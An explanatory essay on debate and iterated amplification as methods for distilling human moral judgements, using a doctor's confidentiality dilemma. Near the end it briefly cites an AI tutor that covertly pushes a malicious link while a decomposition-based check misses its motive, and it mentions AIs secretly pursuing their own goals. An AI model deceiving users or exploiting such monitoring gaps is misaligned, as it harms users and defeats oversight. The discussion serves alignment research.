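# Distilling human moral heuristics through debate and iterated amplification

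## What the method is for and how its parts fit together

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposals for helping people make better judgements and then training AI on those judgements. In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers to a question, and a person decides which answer is more true and useful. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier parts, has copies of the current AI model answer them, and assembles a final answer. Both procedures are slow, so the aim is to train a model that quickly gives the answer the assisted person would have reached, without running the procedure.

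Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and iterated amplification in 2018 for any task too complicated for a person to evaluate unaided. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debate as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to let a less capable evaluator supervise a more capable model. For moral questions, the more specific aim is to use people's quick moral judgements to build a model of what those same people would endorse after reflection.

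A doctor has a patient with an inherited mutation that raises the risk of cancer. The patient's sister doesn't know that she may carry it too, and the patient wants the doctor to tell no one. Should the doctor warn the sister?

### Quick judgements and the rules behind them

If asked that question in passing, the doctor would probably say no at once, because the patient spoke in confidence. This is a direct answer, a person's judgement without decomposition, argument or other help. The simplest way to teach a model human values is to collect many direct answers and train on them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, describes this scheme and its weaknesses. People have biases, including a tendency to favour their own group. They also lack knowledge; for example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require details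 of both medicine and law. Some questions need more thought than one person can give them in the time available. Some answers also vary between communities. In a trust game, one community may expect the player who receives money to return at least half, while another has a different norm.

The doctor's case has most of these problems. The patient is in the room and the sister is not, which probably tilts the doctor's sympathy toward the patient. The doctor may not know the odds that a sister carries this mutation, or what the local law says about telling her.

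Psychologists distinguish fast, heuristic thinking (Type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2). Kahneman and Sunstein (2005) call these System I and System II in *Cognitive Psychology of Moral Intuitions*, and hold that the intuitive system typically produces moral indignation, which the reflective system may or may not override. Irving and Askell expect direct answers to reflect mostly fast thinking. They want to capture a combination of the two, so the doctor's instinct about confidences still counts but no longer settles the question.

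Quick moral judgements often rely on moral heuristics, which are rules of thumb, often unstated, that work in familiar cases and can fail in others. One example is "Punish betrayals of trust." This rule works well for a family whose babysitter steals from them, because the theft loses them money and makes them uneasy about leaving their child with anyone. The same rule fails with airbags. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag itself. More than two-thirds of the participants chose the first car, which had nearly double the risk of death. People chose the lower risk when the options were simply 2% and 1.01%, so difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain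 the result. The likely explanation is that being killed by an airbag feels like being betrayed by something meant to protect you.

That example is unusually clear-cut, since almost any moral outlook counts a pointless risk to one's own life as a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *On moral intuitions and moral heuristics*, claims that moral heuristics are pervasive and that people can recognise the resulting errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. He also concedes that the notion can be understood in different ways. The claim looks shakier in the doctor's case, where no figure like 1.01% proves that silence is an error. Someone who thinks confidentiality binds absolutely will reply that the rule gave the right answer.

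A moral principle is a general statement of what is right or wrong, such as "A doctor may break a confidence when silence would expose an identifiable person to serious and preventable harm." People can use a heuristic without putting it into words, but a principle is stated explicitly, so people can test it against cases and argue about its exceptions.

Writing such principles directly into a machine fails even when everybody agrees on them. Askell explained why at a conference in London in 2018, using the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking their hand is needless harm, but pushing them to the ground to get them out of the path of a car is not. People see the difference immediately, although the rule doesn't define harm or specify when it is justified. She stressed that this problem arises in everyday situations as well as in unusual ones such as trolley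 problems. The doctor's principle has the same weakness, because its meaning depends almost entirely on how one interprets "serious" and "preventable".

### One pass through the procedure

No one appears to have published a complete run of the procedure on moral questions, so the doctor's case can only illustrate how such a run would work.

The method begins with a set of questions, including the doctor's question and many related ones. Amplification also needs the smaller questions that someone might ask while working out an answer, because the model has to handle those before it can help with larger ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) makes the system's designer responsible for choosing the set.

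A person then works on a question with assistance. In amplification, the person might ask how likely the sister is to carry the mutation, what she could do if she knew, and what the patient stands to lose. Independent copies of the current model answer, and the person reads the answers and decides. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*, one system might argue for warning the sister and another for silence. Each can attack the other's claims until a human judge picks a winner. Unlike the copies in amplification, debaters have a side to defend, and the design relies on their rivalry to expose mistakes.

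Moral judgement enters when the human weighs the subanswers. The model can supply the genetics, but somebody has to weigh breaking a confidence against failing to prevent a cancer. Christiano and colleagues say that the standard for a good answer is only implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. In their example, copies of the model estimate the costs and usefulness of two designs for a public transit system, and someone must then decide how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. The hope is that the model picks up these values while it learns to be competent. Later in training it may help with the weighing too, which makes it harder to tell how much of the weighing the human still does.

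Human time is too scarce for this much deliberation on every question, so both designs train a model to stand in for the human. In amplification, this second model learns to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the answers. In debate, a judge model learns to predict the human judge's verdicts. Amplification trains the answering model to imitate assisted answers, most of them produced with the stand-in instead of the human. This step is distillation, which means training a faster model to reproduce the answers of a slower, assisted procedure. Debate as Irving and colleagues present it uses reinforcement learning instead, so the systems play against each other and receive reward for winning. After training, most of this procedure is no longer needed, and a debate-trained system can give its opening answer without a debate.

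Then the cycle repeats with the better model. At the start of amplification, the model answers at random, so the human is effectively working alone, and the model first learns to copy the simple answers the human can give unaided. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones for the model, which learns these harder answers too. The gain in each round can be small. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten agents together did only 10% better than one, the result would still be a useful training signal.

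The method still has to produce some gain, and amplification assumes that a human coordinating several copies of the model will do better than a single copy. Debate assumes instead that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Neither assumption clearly holds for moral questions. If every copy has absorbed the doctor's reflex about confidentiality, a human who consults ten copies may get only that same reflex from each.

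### Where the proposals came from

The underlying idea predates both methods, and Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) is its first careful statement in this line of work. Indirect normativity, a term Christiano takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his formalisation was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

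In January 2016 Christiano proposed a more workable version of idealised deliberation, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine to consult. This definition produces an endless tree of copies of one human, each passing questions down to further copies. Christiano offered it as the best precise account he then had of a person's enlightened judgement, while acknowledging that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build such a tree, but amplification is a way to approach it by training. The 2018 paper describes the hoped-for result as an agent that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

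*AI safety via debate* reports that Irving and colleagues found debate while trying to understand amplification better, although the debate paper appeared in May 2018 and the amplification paper only in October. Neither paper tested its method on moral questions. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hard-coded program in place of the human. They say these experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. They also note that someone could believe debate settles whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because it is unclear whether argument can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments.

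Irving and Askell took up that worry in February 2019. They argued that only experiments on people could show whether humans are good enough judges, and they called on social scientists to help run them. Since AI systems were then far from able to debate in natural language, they proposed using humans as both debaters and the judge. Language models can now debate in text, and by 2024 researchers were training them to do so through self-play. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes more than any computer can run. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly.

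### Judging cases and stating principles

The procedure produces a model that judges cases. It does not reduce people's moral judgements to a short list of rules, as the word "distilling" might suggest outside machine learning.

Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complex to describe with simple rules. By values they mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, as opposed to general goals such as happiness or loyalty. Part of the complexity comes from facts. In their example, a rule that mentions gender needs a model that can recognise gender, and they cite a finding that commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. People also have correct intuitions for which they cannot state the rule. Irving and Askell therefore propose asking people about particular cases and training a model on the answers.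 The model would then have the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have. Debate and amplification improve the answers used for training but do not change the form of the output.

Looking at how the assisted human reasoned would not yield a list of the model's heuristics either. Christiano and colleagues use the decomposition only during training. The finished model need not follow the same steps, and may learn its own heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They count this flexibility as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. It is awkward for moral questions, because a method meant to correct people's unstated rules of thumb can produce a model with unstated rules of its own. Those rules may match the assisted humans' judgments in every training case but differ from them elsewhere.

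Debate brings out reasons, and a reason can apply to more cases than a verdict can. In Askell's example, someone who learns that people prefer to eat only a certain amount at a meal doesn't have to ask whether they would like an omelette or a thousand hot dogs. If judges of the doctor's case keep siding with the debater who points out that the sister could still have the cancer caught early, that consideration will probably matter in other cases of inherited disease. But it isn't yet a principle, because nobody has said how large the risk must be or whether the patient's reasons for secrecy matter.

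Writing principles down is therefore a further step, with its own methods and its own ways of failing. A trained model might recommend warning the sister about a treatable cancer but staying silent about an untreatable disease, without containing any sentence that explains the difference. Someone would have to propose that sentence, check it against the model's other verdicts, and ask the doctor whether the rule is worth keeping.

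## Deciding what counts as success

The doctor's question has no answer key, so someone has to say what would make a verdict right before a designer can grade a model's verdict on warning the sister. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists three problems in order, which are finding a satisfactory definition of human values, gathering data that fit the definition, and finding algorithms that learn from the data. Irving and Askell are unsure about all three.

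Some people think an action can be objectively good, whatever anyone believes about it. Irving and Askell take no side on that, but they exclude objective goodness as a candidate because nobody can yet train an AI on it. The remaining candidates all start from people's own judgements, and they differ in how much those judgements may change.

### Four targets for one question

The simplest target is the answer people give now. By that standard the doctor's quick "no" is correct, and finding it doesn't require debate or amplification.

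Another target is what people would say if they knew the facts. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B. The doctor may also be mistaken about the facts. Suppose the doctor thinks nothing can be done for a carrier, then learns that the sister has about an even chance of carrying the mutation and that regular screening would probably catch a tumour early. The doctor might now say that the sister should be warned.

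A more demanding target is reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with confident judgements about particular cases and general principles that seem to explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one or the other, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together.

The earlier principle about breaking a confidence to prevent serious harm supports warning the sister, but it would also let a doctor tell the parents of a sixteen-year-old who has admitted to taking dangerous drugs at parties. If our doctor feels sure that this would be wrong, because teenagers would stop confiding in doctors, the doctor must either give up that judgement or add an exception for disclosures that would keep people from seeking help. Adding the exception means reconsidering the sister's case, since patients may avoid genetic tests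 if relatives can learn the results. The doctor might then keep this patient's secret, but tell every future patient before the test that relatives at risk will be informed.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a target for humanity as a whole. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the AI acts on these wishes only to the extent that most existing people, improved in this way, would want the same things. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but agreement on medical confidentiality seems less likely because people start so far apart. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with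 a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end. If improved versions of these people still disagreed about the sister, CEV would give the doctor no answer.

So a model could match the doctor's reflective verdict and still fail a test that uses the informed verdict. The literature on debate doesn't always distinguish these targets. Irving and Askell suggest defining alignment as the answer people would give if they were unbiased, had all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. They call this reflective equilibrium, but their description omits revising principles against cases. A doctor who knew everything and never got tired could still find that the principle conflicts with the judgement about the teenager, and would still have to choose between them.

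### A procedure as the definition

Geoffrey Irving described the aim more loosely in the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He treated reflective equilibrium and CEV as rough synonyms for what a person would conclude after thinking very carefully for a very long time. He called this a strange definition because no single human can think for that long. A usable definition has to divide the thinking into pieces.

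Irving claimed that amplification and debate each define long human thought and provide an algorithm for approximating it. In amplification, the right answer is the one people would reach by working through the whole tree of subquestions below the original question. In debate, it is the one that would emerge if somebody considered every possible argument about the question and picked out the most important. Training then tries to reproduce that answer while visiting only a small part of the subquestions or arguments.

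Christiano's 2012 formalisation of indirect normativity has a similar starting point but produces a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes, as *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reflection, explains. HCH produces judgements that people can consult one question at a time. In the doctor's case, a utility function would score the future in which the sister knows against the one in which she doesn't, while HCH would answer the question directly. An AI following Christiano's scheme would have to predict where an extremely long human deliberation would end. An exact prediction may need too much computing power, and it is hard to say which approximations would be acceptable. An attraction of the scheme is that its designer doesn't have to settle what morality is beforehand, since the people deliberating can work on that too.

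Using one procedure as both definition and approximation causes a problem, as one of Irving's examples shows. He describes an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés, identical except that one name sounded white and the other black. The résumés with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks. Irving then imagines a group of people using amplification to assess a candidate. None of them wants to be racist, but they never think to ask whether the name is affecting their judgement, so the bias enters their answers at every level of the tree.

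Irving clearly thinks the group has made a mistake, and he offers debate as a remedy because an opponent could point out the bias. If the tree defined the right answer, there would be no mistake. So he is judging amplification by an outside standard, perhaps what these people would say if they noticed the effect of the name. Anyone who runs the procedure on moral questions also needs such a standard, or no result could count as a failure.

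Calling the output a success involves three separate claims: that long reflection would lead to a definite answer, that the procedure gets close to that answer, and that people have reason to accept it.

### Does reflection lead to one answer?

Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept when applied to humans. They cite Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea that a person is a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If that idea were right, removing the errors would reveal the person's true values. Irving and Askell think that moral judgements come from a messy combination of brain areas and that reasoning plays only a limited part.

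Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealised version of you would value, which had been roughly his own best guess about ethics. He contrasts humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. They can make Clippy cleverer and better informed while checking that the goal in the slot stays the same. Humans have no such slot, because our beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and the idealisation has to turn them into a coherent set of values. Nobody can check whether it preserved the person's real values, because on this view those are whatever the idealisation produces.

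The outcome of reflection could depend on details such as which of two novels a person reads first, even if they eventually read both. Reflective equilibrium also needs a rule for how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. A doctor who cares most about simplicity might give up the judgement about the teenager, while one who trusts intuitions would keep adding exceptions to the principle. Carlsmith considers using whatever balance works in physics or mathematics, where there are right answers to check against, but he asks why the same method should govern values if there is no independent truth about them for it to track. There is also no obvious reason to stop at ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years, rather than a hundred copies thinking for a billion.

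*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls a person's values under-defined when there is no uniquely correct way to identify them, even given every fact about that person. One sign would be that small changes in how the person reflects lead to very different values. The essay describes someone reflecting in a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and as much time as they want. Even there, somebody has to make choices that could affect the result. Years alone might make the person lonely, but companions would influence their views. If the outside world were paused, problems that once seemed desperate might lose their urgency, and our doctor might care less about the sister after a decade without seeing a patient.

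There are two main replies. One is that reflection may converge, so that most reasonable procedures lead to similar values. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, but it is only a hope, since nobody has run the reflections that would confirm it. The other reply, which seems stronger to me in practice, is that some vagueness is tolerable.

The target can exclude some verdicts even if it doesn't settle whether the doctor should warn the sister or stay silent. Carlsmith points out that bald people exist even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald. Similarly, his possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but almost all of them would reject a life devoted to eating bricks. Hardly any course of reflection would lead our doctor to tell the patient's employer about the mutation.

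Irving and Askell also expect disagreements to survive reflection. They would count an AI as aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work out however the uncertainty resolves. When no such action exists, they suggest waiting and gathering more data, which they think is usually safe over the long term. They admit that a driver whose brakes have failed can't wait. The doctor can't really wait either, because doing nothing means staying silent, and the sister could develop cancer in the meantime.

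### How close does the procedure get?

Even if the doctor's long reflection had a definite outcome, nobody could observe it to measure how far a debate fell short of it. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that whether debate achieves the ideal is a complicated question with empirical and theoretical parts. He also described the ideal as a limit we are not going to reach.

He was more interested in whether a procedure brings up things that people would otherwise miss. In the résumé case, an AI could tell the employer to ignore the name and focus on education and experience. This is a useful test because most employers would agree, once they saw the effect, that the name shouldn't matter. But it only shows that the procedure can remove a bias people already reject. We learn little from it about a question like the doctor's, where people disagree about which of their reactions is the bias.

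A person seeking reflective equilibrium compares many cases with one principle, but in amplification, one copy of the model might handle the teenager's case and another the sister's. The conflict between their answers could then go unnoticed unless the human thinks to ask about both.

A more modest standard is reflective endorsement, which means accepting a judgement or principle after considering the relevant facts, arguments and cases. The doctor can read the debate, look at a few similar cases, think for a week, and say whether the verdict still seems right. A week is far short of unlimited thought, and the doctor may accept a bad argument. But a designer can observe the doctor's answer, unlike the result of unlimited thought.

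### Why accept the answer?

One of Carlsmith's objections is that an idealized version of himself may lack authority over his present self. Knowing everything relevant would take far more memory than a human brain has, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain the appeal in terms the present Carlsmith would understand, though he mentions abstract jazz. He also warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same transformation, but it isn't clear that this gives him any reason to agree now.

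Carlsmith's present endorsement of that way of improving his views doesn't settle whether the transformation has authority, because people are often torn about how to reflect, just as they are about what to value, and their present opinions about reflection may be mistaken too. His approval after the transformation doesn't settle it either, since someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could probably make you approve of the brainwashing as well.

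Irving's remarks suggest a different reply. If a very smart person has a better way of making a decision, he expects that person to be able to explain it rather than ask him to take it on faith. A debater who could only offer galaxy Joe's explanation would probably lose. Requiring an explanation that humans can follow means the human who has to live with the answer can understand it, but it also excludes any insight that humans can't follow. Irving also concedes that the arguments a system gives may be rationalisations, and an argument can persuade people without giving them a good reason.

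A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed idealising in "baby steps", with each version of the person approving the next, and Carlsmith thought this reasonable. Amplification works somewhat like this, since each round gives the human only a slightly better model to consult. The commenter warned that even the simplest steps involve value judgements. Many small steps can also add up to a large change, and the person who started might not approve of the result.

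Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith responds that the friend could reject that self. This seems right for changes in what a person fundamentally cares about, but less persuasive for corrections of factual mistakes. Fred wants the diamond, so he has every reason to accept box B, and a doctor who wants to prevent cancer has a similar reason to accept a correction about screening. The more reflection changes the doctor's priorities rather than correcting such mistakes, the more the doctor needs a separate reason to accept the result.

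### Would people defer to a procedure?

Whether people would accept the results of reflection is partly an empirical question. For *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed roughly 1,000 US workers, who were not nationally representative. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

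The researchers then asked how far people agreed with seven statements about where good social policy comes from. One was that it "comes from thinking really long about the issue", and another was that it results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. The others concerned democracy, world-class experts, happiness, consent, and the views of friends and family. Participants considered each statement as it stood and then in an imagined future society where everyone was well educated, well intentioned and much smarter than the smartest people today. Agreement rose in the imagined society. It fell when the researchers added that the method would lead to the opposite of the participant's own view, and fell further when the disagreement was about abortion. Even then, participants on average leaned towards agreeing with every method except asking friends and family.

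That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train AI on the results of reflection, but the question was hypothetical and concerned social policy. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements put to them. Most participants expected these methods to move society towards their own views. Those who expected this more strongly tended to agree more, although the correlations were all below 0.5.

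Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested the result in a follow-up survey, published in October 2022. Changing the wording of the answers made little difference. Agreement fell when participants learned that the people deciding had different moral or political views from their own. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the wise future humans with AIs, even though they described the AIs as equally intelligent, educated and well meaning. This matters for debate and amplification because a person who trusts human deliberation may not trust a machine that has learned to imitate its results.

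In a third survey, published in March 2023 as *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, the team asked 1,000 Americans what instructions an AI should follow as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. The researchers needed five trial versions before participants understood what kind of AI the questions described. Participants rated following the users' own values well, except when the AI was advising on government policy, and gave very low ratings to letting the company choose the instructions.

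One option came close to the target Irving describes: the AI should do what it believes its users "would do if they had a very long time to think about it". Options involving reflection generally did better than the others. However, the most consistently popular option was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed would be best for society. That instruction leaves the AI to decide what "best" means, which a definition of success has to specify. The team ran this survey before the release of ChatGPT, so few participants had ever used anything like the machines they were judging.

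## Breaking a moral question into smaller questions

The doctor could spend an hour thinking alone about whether to warn the sister, or spend the same hour asking smaller questions and reading the answers. Amplification relies on the second approach producing a better verdict.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the human H and the model X. When H works on a question with help from copies of X, they write the combination as Amplifyᴴ(X). Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

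1. The system draws a question from the training set, such as the one about the sister. H writes a subquestion, X answers it, and H writes another. After a fixed number of these exchanges H answers the original question, and the system stores everything H did.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to stand in for H.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions with copies of X. The system records each question together with the final answer.
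4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

Each pass splits a question only once. The decomposition gets deeper over time because X's answer to a subquestion draws on earlier rounds in which H or H′ split similar questions. H′ needs constant retraining because, as X improves, the answers it gives H differ from those in the older records.

The work involves three jobs: choosing the subquestions, answering them, and deciding whether the answers are sound and what conclusion they support together. X answers the subquestions, and H does the other two jobs, at least until X is good enough to suggest subquestions itself. So nobody except H reviews H's choice of subquestions.

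If X imitated perfectly in every round, it would eventually give the same answers as HCH, the endless tree of copies of one human. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that a trained model will fall short of this because some slow work has no quick equivalent.

The definition of HCH also leaves some answers undetermined. A commenter on Paul Christiano's forum post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that HCH is a fixed point, meaning a pattern of answers that reproduces itself when each copy consults the next, and that there are probably many such patterns, some of them weird. If the doctor simply puts the question about the sister to the machine and repeats its answer, both "warn her" and "stay silent" fit the definition. Cutting the tree off at some depth removes the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom have no machine and must answer for themselves.

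The 2018 experiments showed that the loop can work when given good decompositions. On all five algorithmic puzzles, X learned almost as quickly from amplification as from the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while H′ needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. This difference is the best reason to hope that a few busy humans could supervise the process. But a hand-written program did the splitting in every puzzle, and nobody has a program that splits the doctor's question correctly.

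For anything beyond puzzles, Christiano and colleagues relied on the hypothesis that every question breaks down into easier questions whose answers settle the original one, which the guide calls the factored cognition hypothesis. The hope described in the guide is that repeated splitting will eventually reach questions a smart person could answer in 15 minutes. If the hypothesis fails at any jump in difficulty, the model may stop improving there.

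### The doctor's question as a tree

The tree below, an invented example, splits the question "Should the doctor warn the sister?" into three parts, and each part into three leaf questions, which someone answers directly.

| Part | Leaf question | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the sister if she never hears? | How likely is she to carry the mutation? | Factual |
| | How much would screening lower her risk of dying? | Factual |
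| | How much does it matter that she can decide for herself? | Moral |
| What does breaking the confidence cost? | What does the patient fear would happen? | Factual |
| | Would other patients start avoiding genetic tests? | Factual |
| | How wrong is it to break a confidence, apart from any harm that follows? | Moral |
| Is there a way to avoid overriding the patient? | Would the patient tell the sister after another conversation? | Factual |
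| | Could the doctor warn her without revealing who has the mutation? | Factual |
| | How hard may a doctor press someone who has said no? | Moral |

Splitting clearly helps with the factual leaves, where a model with good medical knowledge could correct a doctor who is mistaken about screening.

The moral leaves are less promising. A person who has to say quickly how wrong it is to break a confidence will probably say "very", out of the same reflex that produced the doctor's direct answer. The split has moved the heuristic from the top of the tree to the bottom without anyone examining it. H could split this leaf again, perhaps by asking whom a breach of confidence harms and whether trust matters when a breach harms nobody. But however many times H splits the question, somebody eventually has to say that something matters and how much. Splitting still helps, because the reflexive answer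 is now written down separately, where a careful checker might question it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar difficulty in overseeing AI systems that do safety research. The paper notes that amplification and debate both assume one human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts will still disagree about some subtasks. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. It's hard to say whether the moral leaves in the doctor's case are easier to judge, because philosophers have argued about "How wrong is it to break a confidence?" for as long as they have argued about the original question.

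Heuristics enter again when H combines the answers. Suppose X answers that the sister has an even chance of carrying the mutation, that screening would probably catch a tumour early, that the patient dreads the family finding out, and that breaking a confidence is very wrong. These answers don't settle which consideration should take priority. A doctor who feels that harm done by speaking is worse than harm done by silence will lean towards silence, although no leaf question was about whether that difference matters. H′ then learns the same tendency from the records and applies it to thousands of other questions.

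### How errors add up

Suppose H splits each of the nine leaves into three more. The tree now has a depth of three and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 leaves. If X gets each leaf wrong 2% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 27 are right is 0.98²⁷, or about 58%. The chance would be 83% with nine leaves, and 19% with 81 leaves, which is one level deeper. The tree with 27 leaves also has 13 combining steps, which can go wrong too. At the same error rate, all 40 leaves and combining steps go right only 45% of the time.

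These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong leaf doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. If X puts the sister's chance of carrying the mutation at 45% when it is really 50%, the doctor will almost certainly decide the same way.

Independent mistakes are also fairly easy to fix. If H asks three copies of X each leaf question and takes the majority answer, the error rate per leaf falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and all 27 majority answers are right 97% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a similar method on a far larger scale. It splits a task into single steps and, at each step, samples answers from a language model until one leads the others by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method stays practical for a million steps even when the model gets nearly one step in ten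 wrong. The correction depends on the samples being independent.

Voting can't fix a mistake that every copy makes. Suppose each of the 27 leaves produces a score from −10 (stay silent) to +10 (warn her), H averages the scores, and the correct average is +1, so the doctor should warn the sister. If each score is off by a random amount, typically about 2 points, most of the errors cancel. The average is then typically off by 2/√27, or about 0.4 points, and H reaches the wrong verdict roughly once in 200 attempts. If instead every copy has absorbed the doctor's reflex about confidentiality and scores each leaf 2 points too low, the average is −1 and the doctor stays silent every time. Adding more leaves would shrink the random error but not the shared one.

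The calculation of how often all 27 leaves are right doesn't capture this problem. If all the copies made the same mistakes 2% of the time, all 27 leaves would be right together 98% of the time, which sounds like an improvement on 58%. But a moral reflex can affect every answer to which it's relevant. It is also harder to spot than random mistakes, which make copies disagree and so show the checker where to look. When all 27 copies have the same reflex, they agree with one another and seem to confirm the answer. In the doctor's tree, the reflex would mostly affect the moral leaves, so it would shift the average by less than 2 points, but it can act again at every combining step.

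Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, think existing oversight methods can't satisfactorily combine answers whose errors are related. In their example, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new AI isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own, but all ten rely on the same unproven assumption. A reader who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Answers from copies of one model are likely to have related errors because the copies share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that results can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them seem related. They propose testing whether AI agents can combine predictions about connected events. This test works because the outcomes of events eventually become known, but the answers to the doctor's moral leaves don't.

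### Experiments with people and language models

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw a single step, for example one subclaim with its quotations, and rated how likely it was to be true. If the judges' combined rating for any step was too low, the method rejected the whole claim.

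Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 of these claims, 24 of them true and 25 false. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of claims correctly. Of the claims it accepted, 91% were true, but it accepted only 42% of the true claims. A version with quotations but no subclaims reached 65%, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two versions differ significantly. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, so all these figures are probably too high.

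The experts in that study had read the whole review and prepared the decomposition themselves, so the judges did only the checker's job. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, reversed the roles in amplification by giving the questioner's job to a language model. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People supplied answers where its confidence was below 0.8, which happened for about a fifth of the subtasks. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

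The researchers compared the results with people's unassisted answers on 122 questions about which the model was unsure, none of them moral questions. Splitting raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that required looking up several facts in a chain, and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories. On expert-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%, or one right answer out of 12. On three other sets, which asked whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, accuracy fell from 57%, 17% and 100% to zero.

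Some of these groups were very small, and the participants weren't experts. Splitting made no significant difference overall, either on questions the model alone got right or on those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when a task consists of independent parts and hurts when someone has to consider everything together. If so, splitting should help a doctor find out the sister's odds, but there is less reason to expect it to help with the final verdict.

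### The question nobody asks

Splitting a question can fail when no subtask addresses the main issue. In one of the suspicious conversations, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor had a hidden motive, so answering them well couldn't help detect it. Similarly, in some logic puzzles, the model translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but created no subtask for solving the puzzle.

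The doctor's tree has a similar gap, because it has no question about what the doctor told the patient before the genetic test. If the patient agreed beforehand that the clinic would inform relatives at risk, the duty of confidentiality is much weaker than assumed in all nine leaves. The 58% calculation also omits this kind of error, since it covers only the questions in the tree.

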